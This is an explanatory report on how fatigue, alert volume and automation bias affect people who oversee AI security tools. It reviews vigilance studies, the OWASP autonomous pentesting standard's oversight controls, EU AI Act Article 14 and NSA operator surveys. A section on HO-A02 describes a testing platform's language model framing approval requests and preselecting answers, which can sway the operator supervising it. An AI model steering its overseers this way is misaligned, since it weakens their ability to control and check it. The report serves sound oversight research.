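# Fatigue and cognitive load in human oversight of AI-assisted security work: session limits, forced breaks and review pauses

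## The four measures and the ways tired reviewers fail

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) defines human oversight of AI as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, usually while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently. In computer security, the people who do this work read a machine's output for hours at a stretch, checking warnings, confirming reported flaws and approving actions that software proposes. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people find it hard to keep up this sort of watching. There is much less evidence on whether any given rule about sessions or breaks reduces the mistakes.

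Two jobs will serve as examples. The first is that of an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The analyst works through a queue of alerts, which are automatic signals of a possible attack. An AI assistant has ordered the queue, written a short explanation of each alert and sometimes proposed an action, such as cutting a laptop off from the network. The analyst triages each alert by deciding whether it is real, how urgent it is and whether any proposed action goes ahead. Most of the alerts she opens are harmless. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* compares the job to looking for a needle in a haystack and describes it as tedious work that demands close attention for long periods.

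The other example is a tester whom a company pays to find weaknesses before criminals do. Her AI tool scans a web application and returns a list of findings, or suspected flaws. She tries to reproduce each one and decides whether it is real, how serious it is and whether it belongs in her report. Either woman can dismiss a real problem or pass on a false one. The tester usually has more time, because a flaw will still be there after a break, while an attacker inside the network may be gone.

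### Four measures

| Measure | What sets it off | What the person does | What the AI does meanwhile | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cap | A set length of review | Stops, or hands over to someone else | Keeps sorting for the next reviewer; actions that need approval wait | Missed problems late in a long session |
| Forced break | The schedule or the software, whether or not the reviewer feels tired | Rests, then returns to the same work | Keeps sorting; urgent alerts go to a colleague | The same decline, before the reviewer notices it |
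| Volume-triggered pause | A set number of findings or decisions | Stops reviewing; may rest or recheck recent decisions | Holds back new findings, or stops scanning | Ever thinner scrutiny of items that look alike |
| Delayed review | A critical decision, however fresh the reviewer | Waits before it takes effect, or looks again later, perhaps with a colleague | Holds the action, or takes only a step that someone can undo | One hasty judgement with large consequences |

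Software does not tire, so the AI can keep working while the reviewer takes a break. If it produces six findings a minute during a ten-minute break, the reviewer returns to a backlog of sixty and may rush to clear it. Pausing the AI as well avoids the backlog but may give an attacker ten more minutes.

Time limits and decision limits can also take effect at different points. An analyst who clears 200 trivial alerts in half an hour would trigger two pauses if one were required after every 100 decisions, but she would not reach a two-hour cap. Which limit protects her better depends on whether her judgement is impaired more by time spent or by decisions made. If the disputed idea of decision fatigue is correct, and judgement worsens as decisions pile up, the decision limit would protect her better. Delayed review allows some time for a mistake to come to light before anyone acts on it, but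 leaves the reviewer just as tired.

### Four causes of error

"Tired" covers several conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reviewer who has lost sleep is slow from the first alert of the shift, so a session cap at hour four comes four hours too late. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a simple reaction test in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears. Even three-minute versions of the test detect partial sleep loss. The remedy is sleep, which is a matter for whoever draws up the roster. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that sleep loss also worsens the decline over a session, especially when the task is demanding.

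Time on task, which is how long someone has worked at the same thing without a break, affects even people who slept well. As it grows, they get worse at detecting rare signals, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Session caps and forced breaks directly limit time on task.

A reviewer may also face too much at once. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 48 men watch 4, 8 or 16 radar targets for two hours, with ten critical signals in each half hour. Only the men with 16 targets grew slower as the session went on. In that study a heavy load worsened performance over time, but load can also impair performance from the start. The U.S. Army's *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961) noted that on more complex watching tasks detection starts low and then changes little. Rest will not do much for a reviewer who was overloaded in the first minute and needs either fewer things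 on the screen or a colleague's help.

The last cause is habituation to false alarms. Alert fatigue, the weaker response that follows many false or unimportant alerts, can come from sensible learning. Klein and Feltmate describe "probability matching", in which observers first overestimate how often a real signal will come, then lower their rate of reporting towards the true rate. An analyst who has seen 300 harmless alerts in a row has correctly learned that real attacks are rare in her queue, and she will act on that when the 301st is an attack. Researchers have also studied this prevalence effect in airport X-ray screening. Punishing wasted effort makes the problem worse. In work that the U.S. Army summarised, people who were penalised for looking and finding nothing looked far less often afterwards. A break doesn't change the share of false alarms, so the remedy is to tune the alerts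 or to tell reviewers which of their calls were right. Approval fatigue, in which people approve repeated requests with less and less scrutiny, is closely related.

### Mackworth's clock

The evidence on time on task begins with British airborne radar observers who hunted German U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more of the blips that marked U-boats as their watch went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why.

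Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. Participants had to report when the pointer occasionally skipped a step, which Shalev says happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

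*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter that reviews this research with tank crews in mind, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In later studies, the decline ended 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. The people who took the half-hour break recovered fully.

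Mackworth tried two other conditions. In one, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone after an hour, and participants had orders to be on high alert while it was there. This made no difference to their performance. Shalev calls the telephone message motivating, while Klein and Feltmate class the call as an interruption, like the break. The distinction matters when designing forced breaks because software can interrupt analysts but mostly can't encourage them. The danger-zone result suggests that a simpler remedy, a banner telling analysts to stay alert, may not help.

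*Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) tested breaks more directly. US National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths before a ring of lamps that lit in sequence, and had to press a button whenever a lamp failed to light. Twenty trainees watched for 90 minutes without a pause. Another twenty had ten minutes outside the booth after each of the first two half-hours. The group with breaks kept detecting signals at a high, almost constant rate, while the other group's detection rate declined. The result was the same with 24 signals an hour and with six. Much shorter pauses may also help. Klein and Feltmate cite an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the loss of detections and the slowing of responses.

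Bergum and Lehr also tested people in pairs. Pairs who could talk about the signals kept up a high joint score for the whole 90 minutes, whereas people who sat in pairs but could not mention the signals declined much as solitary watchers did. Some of that advantage comes simply from having two watchers, since two independent watchers who each catch 70 percent of signals will together catch 91 percent. This is also a reason to have a second reader on a critical alert, provided that the second reader is independent of the first.

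There is good evidence that breaks preserve detection in this kind of task, but how far it applies to a SOC is less clear. Mackworth's signal was gone in a second, so anyone who looked away missed it. An alert stays in the queue until an analyst opens it, and she then gathers evidence over minutes. If she fails late in a shift, it may be because she stops investigating too soon, which clock tests don't measure. The experiments don't establish a number of minutes for her break, nor do they justify one cap for everyone. In one study cited in the U.S. Army report, 20 to 50 percent of participants showed no decline. Hemmerich and colleagues also warn that the familiar decline curve describes groups and seldom fits an individual well.

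### Depleted attention or boredom

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. On one view, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. If so, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and in several studies they have. The opposing view is that watching is dull, so the mind drifts to something more interesting. Supporters point to experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks together, and to participants who reported more stray thoughts as the session went on.

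Hemmerich and colleagues also describe accounts that combine the two. In one, the supply of attention stays constant but the control that keeps it on the task weakens, so more of it goes to daydreaming. In another, people unconsciously weigh the value of carrying on against everything else they could be doing. There is also some support for keeping mental load moderate. One experiment found a marked decline under low and high load but none in between, although later work has not always reproduced this result.

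The dispute has practical consequences for the four measures. If attention runs down, a reviewer should rest, and a break spent on email may not restore it. If she is bored, a change of work might help as much as rest, and an AI that takes away all the interesting alerts could make her worse at reviewing the rest. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes often operate together and that no single explanation will cover every case. That seems right for security review, where the work can go from dull to frantic.

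### Sensitivity and criterion

Most of the early experiments counted only detections, but a fall in detections can mean two different things. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the difference with signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a reading of uncertain evidence. Real problems tend to produce stronger evidence than harmless items, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold for the strength of evidence and judges everything above it to be a real problem.

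Two rates describe her performance. The hit rate H is the share of real problems that she calls real, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless items that she calls real. From them come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate to a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells real from false. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence she requires before calling something real. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means she is reluctant to call something real.

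Take an invented queue of 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real, and three reviewers.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Real attacks missed | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Tired and confused | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Tired and reluctant | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 0.60 | 25 | 27 |

For the fresh reviewer, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. The confused reviewer's scores are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is only 1.68. The reluctant reviewer's scores are 0.674 and −1.881, so d′ is again about 2.56, but their average is about −0.60, which makes c about 0.60.

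Both tired reviewers miss more attacks than the fresh one, but only the confused reviewer has become worse at telling real alerts from false ones. The reluctant reviewer can still tell them apart as well as before, but now demands more proof before passing one on. She misses the most attacks of the three, yet a manager may think she is the best analyst because 75 of the 102 alerts she passes on are real, compared with 90 of the fresh reviewer's 180.

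The two problems also have different remedies. Clearer evidence on the screen might help the confused reviewer, while the reluctant one may need to be told how much harm a miss can do, or what share of the items in the queue are real. Rest could help either of them. The psychologist Donald Broadbent suspected as early as 1961 that recovery after a rest pause was itself a change of criterion, so improvement after a break does not show which problem the reviewer had.

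Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether a long watch mainly lowers observers' sensitivity or makes their criterion stricter. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity fell. Klein and Feltmate trace the later debate. Research in the 1970s concluded that sensitivity fell mainly in tasks that presented an event at least every two and a half seconds and required observers to compare each item with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in most of them, across many kinds of task.

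Thomson and colleagues replied that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity could be an artefact. Observers in these studies raise very few false alarms. If the false-alarm rate, F, is already close to zero, it can't fall any further. When a reviewer becomes more reluctant to report a target, only her hit rate drops, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that didn't happen. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and added some lures, names of creatures without four legs, to draw more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far. A SOC that tried to calculate d′ from a quiet week, with a handful of real attacks, would have the same problem.

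### Automation bias

Everything so far would also apply to a person watching a pointer, but an AI assistant makes recommendations, which creates a risk of automation bias. This is the habit of following a machine's recommendation without checking enough other evidence. It can lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack because the assistant labelled it harmless, or to cut off a working server because the assistant labelled it compromised. Even a well-rested reviewer can make these mistakes, particularly if the assistant has been right all week. Tiredness plausibly makes the bias worse, since agreeing takes the least effort, but a break won't correct a reviewer's excessive trust in the tool.

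The bias also makes d′ misleading. A reviewer who copies every verdict has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the AI. If the AI is good, her d′ will be high even though she has contributed nothing. Her value as an overseer depends on how she handles the items the AI gets wrong, so Langer and colleagues include detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among the measures of effective oversight.

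A reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show how many errors the reviewer makes. Suppose the AI gives 100 verdicts and five are wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all agrees 100 percent of the time and lets five errors through. A second reviewer overrules only the five wrong verdicts, agreeing 95 percent of the time and making no errors. A third also agrees 95 percent of the time, but overrules five correct verdicts and accepts the five wrong ones, which makes ten errors.

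Speed alone is also a poor measure of how carefully someone is reviewing. Someone who approves in two seconds may be an expert recognizing a familiar pattern, or may not be reading. Slow responses don't prove care either. In one of the early experiments that Klein and Feltmate describe, people detected more and made fewer false reports when they were responding fastest. A change in one reviewer's pace may be a reason to look at their work, but it doesn't show how often they make mistakes.

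Checking whether reviewers' verdicts are right requires knowing the correct answers. A team can slip known attacks and known harmless alerts into the queue, or have a second analyst review a random sample without seeing the first verdict. The sample has to include alerts that the first analyst closed, because missed attacks can go unnoticed for months, whereas colleagues soon notice false alarms.

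## What the OWASP testing standard and the EU AI Act require

Such checks take staff time, so it matters whether anything requires a company to run them or to limit how long its reviewers work. Two obvious places to look are OWASP's voluntary standard for AI tools that do security testing and the EU AI Act.

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission. They first agree with the owner which machines they may touch, then look for ways in (reconnaissance), try them out (exploitation) and report what worked. Autonomous platforms now do much of this themselves, with a language model choosing the target and the technique. In April 2026 OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security through open projects, released version 0.1.0 of a standard for such platforms, the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS). The project page still lists 0.1.0 as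 the latest version. APTS covers governance: how a platform keeps to the permitted targets, how people stop it, what records it leaves and who approves its actions. It leaves methods of finding flaws to older guides.

### Tiers and autonomy levels

OWASP's APTS has 173 requirements in three tiers, and 19 of the requirements are on human oversight. A platform that meets the 72 requirements of Tier 1 stays within its permitted targets, stops immediately on command and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, largely about transparency and evidence that outsiders can verify. Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous platforms.

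Each requirement also uses the word MUST or SHOULD. In technical standards, a MUST is normally unconditional, while a SHOULD lets a company depart from it for a good reason. OWASP also lists advisory practices in an appendix, outside the tiers, so a platform can ignore all of them and still conform. OWASP has no certification body, and a vendor may assess its own product.

The standard also ranks platforms by autonomy, from L1 to L4. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned and often critical blog post, explains the levels. At L1, the tester orders every action and the tool carries out one technique at a time. At L2, the tool can combine techniques within a phase but needs approval before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. At L3, it runs whole attacks within pre-approved boundaries. At L4, it finds new targets and runs campaigns against many of them, while a person reads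 weekly summaries.

A reviewer is likely to fail in different ways at different levels. In a test of 50 machines, for example, a tester at L2 may face 50 near-identical requests to begin exploitation, which invites approval fatigue. At L3 most of those requests disappear, and she watches for the rare moment when the tool reaches a boundary, which is much closer to watching Mackworth's clock. At L4 she may read a week's activity in one sitting and have too much to take in. A single session cap is unlikely to suit all three levels.

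### Requirements that bear on tired overseers

Five of the oversight requirements in the list that OWASP (2026) updated on 26 April bear most directly on fatigue and workload.

| Requirement | Tier | Force | Why it matters for a tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HO-003, decision timeout and default-safe behaviour | 1 | MUST | Her silence need not count as approval |
| HO-006, pause with state preserved | 1 | MUST | She can stop the tool and pick up later from the same point |
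| HO-016, alert fatigue mitigation and aggregation | 2 | SHOULD | She has fewer repetitive alerts to read |
| HO-018, operator qualification, training and competency | 2 | MUST | She knows the tool and the work |
| HO-019, round-the-clock continuity and shift handoff | 2 | SHOULD | A colleague can take over when she stops |

None of the 19 titles mentions a session cap, a break or a pause after a set number of findings, though the text beneath them may be more specific. Some researchers have proposed enforced breaks for people who oversee AI. The tiers and wording show that OWASP put more weight on the software's behaviour than on people and their workload. The table's two requirements about the software's behaviour are compulsory from Tier 1, while the three about people and their workload start at Tier 2, and two of those are only SHOULDs.

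Seven of the Tier 1 MUSTs create work for a human operator. They cover approval gates at L1 and L2, decisions before irreversible actions, four kinds of escalation, and notifications through several channels. A vendor therefore has to implement all seven before it reaches the one requirement whose title mentions alert fatigue.

#### Timeouts and pauses

A decision timeout limits how long the software waits for an answer, and the default determines what it does if none comes. In a penetration test the safe default is usually to leave the action undone, because skipping an attack does far less harm than crashing a customer's database. The choice is harder in a SOC. If the AI proposes cutting a laptop off from the network while the analyst is away, doing nothing may leave an attacker inside, but going ahead may interrupt a colleague's legitimate work. Someone has to decide in advance which mistake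 is worse for each kind of action.

OWASP's *Safety Controls* implementation guide, which is advisory, recommends an answer within 15 minutes for medium-impact actions and 30 minutes for high-impact ones. For critical actions, it calls for a senior person's approval and live confirmation by an operator.

These figures limit how long a request may wait, not how long the tester may work, and they can put pressure on her. Suppose a tool sends 30 medium-impact requests an hour and she needs three minutes to judge each one properly, so she gets through only 20. After half an hour, five requests are waiting and a new one will wait 15 minutes. After that, requests begin to lapse. A safe default prevents harm to the customer's systems, but the test stalls, and the easy way to get it moving is to read faster. A ten-minute break would use up two-thirds of the window for any request that arrived as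 the break began.

The pause in HO-006 could solve that last problem. If the platform stops and keeps its place, the tester can rest without returning to a backlog or repeating hours of scanning. The guide's kill switch is more drastic, halting new actions within five seconds and cutting every connection within sixty. The pause removes a practical objection to forced breaks but doesn't impose them, and a tired reviewer may be slow to notice that she should use it.

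#### Limits that count the wrong thing

The guide does contain something that resembles a volume-triggered pause. For requirement SC-007 the platform gives each of its own actions a risk score, which shrinks with time:

current risk = base risk × e^(−λt)

In this formula, t is the time in hours since the action, and λ sets how fast the score fades. The guide recommends a λ of 0.1 for ordinary tests and 0.05 for sensitive ones. With λ at 0.1, an action that scores 10 counts for about 9.0 after one hour and 8.2 after two. Three such actions an hour apart add up to about 27 when the third occurs, so a platform set to halt at 25 would stop. After four hours with no new risk, the total returns to zero.

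But this score measures possible damage to the customer's systems. A tester could wear herself out approving 200 trivial actions and barely raise the score. A team could apply the same arithmetic to a reviewer's decisions, but it would first need to know how quickly her judgement recovers, and the guide's values for λ don't describe that. The guide also cites no experiments for any of its numbers. The time limit in SC-013, a Tier 3 SHOULD, doesn't track fatigue either, because it ends the test after a set duration whether one tester has watched throughout or four have taken turns.

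#### Alerts, training and handovers

Aggregation, the remedy in the title of HO-016, means grouping related alerts into one item. Suppose a queue holds 300 alerts, three of them real and 297 of them harmless alerts from one misconfigured server. Merging the 297 leaves four items, three of them real. But if a real attack ends up in the merged group, the analyst can dismiss it with the same click as the rest.

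OWASP also lists alert fatigue in the guide as a pitfall of over-sensitive thresholds. It recommends adjusting the rules that end a test automatically if more than 5 percent of their triggers are false. Other parts of APTS are less specific. A platform must flag text from a target that looks like an instruction to the AI, but *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* objects that the standard sets no acceptable rate of false flags, so a vendor can't tell when there are so many that operators ignore them.

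Training may help a reviewer recognise automation bias, but it does little to prevent the effects of long hours. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay were well trained, and their performance still declined during a watch.

Shift handoff matters more for the four measures, because a session cap works only if somebody can take over. APTS requires a handoff of authority over the kill switch (a MUST) but only recommends one for the shift as a whole (a SHOULD). Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) report in *Passing the Baton* that incident response teams also have limited guidance on handoffs. They interviewed six practitioners about two sets of draft guidelines and found that people differ in how they hand over. Six interviews can't show how many mistakes a handoff causes, so it remains unclear whether short sessions with many handoffs are safer than long sessions with few.

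### How the AI frames the choice

Even a rested operator can choose badly if the way a request is presented favours one answer. On 1 May 2026 the project added an advisory practice on this problem, HO-A02, written by an engineer at Pensar, which makes an open-source AI hacking tool. In *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions*, jorgeraad (2026) argues that the language model in a testing platform often shapes the request for approval as well as the action. It may write the account of the finding, choose the options and preselect an answer. People tend to favour defaults and whatever comes first, so the AI can influence the operator supervising it without anyone intending it, and the audit trail would still record that the operator approved.

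HO-A02 has four parts. The easiest to implement is an extra log field that records whether the operator actively chose an answer or clicked through the default. The platform also logs which model and prompt shaped the screen. It keeps the full set of options, including any that the software filtered out beforehand, so that an auditor can notice if "deny" was missing. High-impact decisions have no preselected answer and give refusal equal prominence. Their options could also appear in random order, and the operator might have to type a confirmation for the most severe actions.

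The log field could be the most useful part for studying approval fatigue. A team could use it to see whether operators click the default more often after the third hour or the hundredth request. An increase would not necessarily mean more mistakes, because the default may be right. Typed confirmation is harder to judge because it slows the operator down, but she may learn to type the word as automatically as she once clicked. jorgeraad relies on general findings about how people use computers and reports no trial with security testers.

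Jinson Varghese Behanan, one of the two project leads, accepted the proposal and marked it as a candidate for version 0.2.0. The proposal remains advisory for now. The project had added a template for recording human reviews earlier, on 23 April, according to hinotoi-agent's *Daily security note* (2026). Such records would help with delayed review.

### One vendor's part in the standard

According to *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?*, every project lead, technical reviewer and named contributor on APTS came from a single company, Astra Security. Astra sells an autonomous testing platform. The post doesn't allege bad faith, but it warns that a vendor in this position could define compliance to match features it already has, and that smaller rivals may lack the resources to meet 173 requirements. It recommends treating APTS as a strong first draft from a biased source. Astra has a clear commercial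 interest in the standard, since its *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* presents APTS to buyers as the standard for judging vendors.

Later changes to the project partly address the criticism. OWASP now counts 14 contributors, and HO-A02 came from an engineer at another company that makes such tools. But a project lead decided that HO-A02 would stay advisory.

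The titles may say much more about software than about working hours because APTS is a standard for platforms, and vendors can build a pause button but can't set their customers' work schedules. Vendor authorship is another possible explanation, though a less innocent one. A limit on how long people may review would have to bind the employer, which a law can do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated category that the Act still allows. Oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider, the company that supplies the system, either builds in oversight measures or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An on-screen break timer would be a built-in measure,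 and a limit on shifts would be a measure for the deployer. A provider could therefore specify a session cap for its customers, but the article does not require it to.

The article says overseers must be able to keep automation bias in mind, but it doesn't mention fatigue, workload or hours. Its one numerical rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is close to having a second, independent reader review a critical alert.

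Most security tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. But under recital 55, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the Act, components meant solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. An AI that only sorts alerts in a power company's SOC would therefore not be high-risk on that basis. A tool that monitors employees for signs of data theft might still be high-risk, because the Act separately lists some systems that monitor workers' behaviour.

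Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, planned to revise its non-binding guide to the Act once the amendments passed. AESIA also points to a draft European technical standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If European rules ever set specific times or counts for people who review AI output, those figures are more likely to appear in a technical standard like this than in the article itself.

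### Guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, has looked more closely at how overseers behave. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, EDPS (2025) argues that many of the assumptions organisations make about people who monitor automated decisions are too optimistic, and that accepting them uncritically can lead to oversight that fails to protect anyone. Effective oversight has to account for the system's limits and for how operators respond to its output. The paper covers automated decision-making in general, so its warning applies to a SOC more easily than its specific remedies do. An analyst mostly judges devices and network traffic, though locking a named employee out of an account is closer to the decisions that data protection law addresses.

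In May 2026 the supervisor followed the paper with a checklist of features that would make human intervention as effective as possible (EDPS, 2026). The supervisor intends it for reflection and for finding gaps, and warns against using it as a formal compliance test. The checklist is for EU bodies, but in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies as a practical way to assess their own oversight.

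*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a difficulty related to the warning about compliance. Checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments with real overseers across their different workplaces take a lot of resources. A session cap is easy to put on a checklist because an inspector could check it against login records, as one could with the twenty-minute limit that EU rules set for airport X-ray screeners. But those records wouldn't show whether a tester still catches the AI's mistakes in the last ten minutes of a permitted session.

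## Fatigue among NSA cyber operators

Celeste Lyn Paul and Josiah Dykstra asked operators at the US National Security Agency (NSA) how tired and frustrated they were before and after a job. Other researchers have given volunteers simulated network traffic and counted the attacks they missed. People have drawn a limit of about five hours per review session from the first kind of study and thirty minutes from the second.

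### The Cyber Operations Stress Survey

The NSA operators carried out tactical cyber operations, using hacking tools to achieve a specific effect on a network. Penetration testing is the same kind of work, so these operators have more in common with penetration testers than with SOC analysts. In *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* (2017), Paul and Dykstra reported that fatigue, frustration and cognitive workload all rose during an operation. Dykstra and Paul published the questionnaire, with results from four NSA sites, in *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (2018). Over three to five weeks at each site, a total of 126 operators filled in 361 surveys. Most had at least two years' experience. The average operation lasted 5.12 hours, with a standard deviation of two hours.

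Operators filled in one side of the form as the operation began and the other as soon as it ended. Both sides asked about fatigue and frustration, because people often arrive tired or annoyed for other reasons. The fatigue question used a scale that the US Air Force had developed for pilots. The form's version had 20 points, labelled from wide awake to exhausted. The second side also asked about workload, teamwork and whether the operator had completed the objective. A trial version asked about caffeinated drinks, but Dykstra and Paul dropped the question when the answers showed no link with stress or fatigue.

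Average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 and frustration from 6.57 to 9.02, according to the slides for Paul and Dykstra's 2018 talk, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*. The slides give the increases as 16 and 12 percent, which are shares of the 20-point scale. eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018) reported that operators were 16 percent more fatigued than before, but average fatigue actually rose 53 percent from its starting level. The average operator was still far from exhausted, going from roughly "okay, somewhat fresh" to "a little tired, less than fresh" if the seven labels are evenly spaced.

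Participation was voluntary and operators could choose which operations to report, so the averages would leave out anyone too tired to fill in the form afterward.

### How the NASA Task Load Index works

The workload questions came from the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire that engineers have used in hundreds of studies. It asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also say which of these mattered most to the task, and those answers weight the total. Dykstra and Paul recommend the simpler raw score, which averages the six ratings and converts them to a scale of 0 to 100:

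raw TLX = 5 × (sum of the six ratings) ÷ 6

The NSA operators' average TLX score was 44.55. There is no agreed level at which a score becomes too high, so a manager can't use the score to decide when to stop a session.

The operators' TLX score of 44.55 also counts feeling successful as added workload. NASA's performance scale normally runs from good to poor, so a higher rating means a higher workload. The NSA form asked operators how successful they had been, with "very high" at the top, and their average answer was 14.2 out of 20. The six averages on the slides produce 44.55 only if the 14.2 is not reversed. Reversing it lowers the score to about 38. This affects comparisons with TLX scores from other security studies, but not the before-and-after rises in fatigue and frustration.

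### The five-hour threshold

*How long is too long for a cyber operation?* (Lynch, 2018) reported that the NSA had found performance dropping after five hours. The researchers' own summary, *Stress and Hacking* (Paul and Dykstra, 2018), contradicts this. It reported no link between performance and the length of an operation, although fatigue and frustration rose 10 percent more in operations longer than five hours than in shorter ones. The correlation between length and operators' ratings of their own success was 0.03, which is close to zero.

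The researchers said on their slides that fatigue and frustration "begin to compound after 5 hours", which suggests a turning point. But five hours is almost exactly the average length of an operation, so the comparison is between the shorter and longer halves of the sample, and a steady rise would produce much the same gap. Fatigue rose by 3.28 points over an average of 5.12 hours, or about 0.64 points an hour. If lengths followed a bell curve, the shorter operations would average about 3.5 hours and the longer ones about 6.7. At 0.64 points an hour, fatigue would rise two points more in the longer group, which is 10 percent of the scale.

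Length may not have caused the increases in fatigue and frustration, because operators were not randomly assigned to long or short operations, and a difficult target could make an operation both longer and more frustrating. Length had a correlation of 0.21 with the increase in fatigue and 0.36 with the increase in frustration, so it accounted for at most 13 percent of the variation in either.

The operators' ratings of their own performance were related to only one other part of the TLX, frustration. The more frustrated they were, the worse they thought they had done. They may have actually done worse, or frustration may have made them judge themselves more harshly. Their ratings also couldn't account for mistakes they never noticed.

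The survey therefore doesn't show how many errors a session cap would prevent. With a five-hour cap, NSA operators would probably finish somewhat less tired. They might type fewer wrong commands, or they might type more because a colleague would have to take over an unfamiliar operation halfway through. The operators weren't triaging alerts, and the survey didn't measure the quality of their work. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on AI alert triage, nonetheless cites Dykstra and Paul to support the claim that overload directly degrades triage quality.

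Dykstra and Paul say that their early findings led to changes in the NSA's operational policy, and that they wanted a baseline before a larger reorganisation. ASIS International's *How to Help Prevent Employee Burnout* describes measures that include exercise during working hours, meditation and mentoring, but it does not mention a session cap among them.

### Missed attacks in simulated traffic

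*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) gives a fuller account of an experiment, first published in 2014, that measured detection directly. The 24 volunteers came from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area. Each watched a screen of internet addresses and port numbers, which identify the machines and services exchanging data. New entries appeared at the top and pushed the older ones down. A new entry that exactly matched one already in its column counted as an attack, and the volunteer had three seconds to press the space bar. After 15 minutes of training, everyone watched for 40 minutes without a break.

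The screen updated either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5 or 20 percent of updates contained an attack. Six people worked under each of the four combinations. The table gives the share of attacks they caught in each ten-minute period.

| Updates a minute | Updates with an attack | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
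| 16 | 5% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 20% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 20% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| All groups | | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 69.1% |

Detection held steady for half an hour and then fell by about 11 percentage points. This differs from the usual vigilance decrement, in which most of the loss comes early. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that the volunteers, who had been told that the task mattered to the Air Force, made an extra effort until they could no longer keep it up.

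The overall decline was statistically significant, but the groups were small. In the group where 5 percent of updates were attacks, each of the six people saw eight updates a minute and so only four attacks in ten minutes, or 24 for the group. The drop in its detection rate from 95.8 to 75 percent amounts to five more missed attacks than in the previous period. The group with the most attacks showed no decline, though with so few people that could be chance. False alarms were below 1 percent and the researchers didn't analyse them, so it isn't clear whether the volunteers became worse at recognising attacks or more reluctant to report them.

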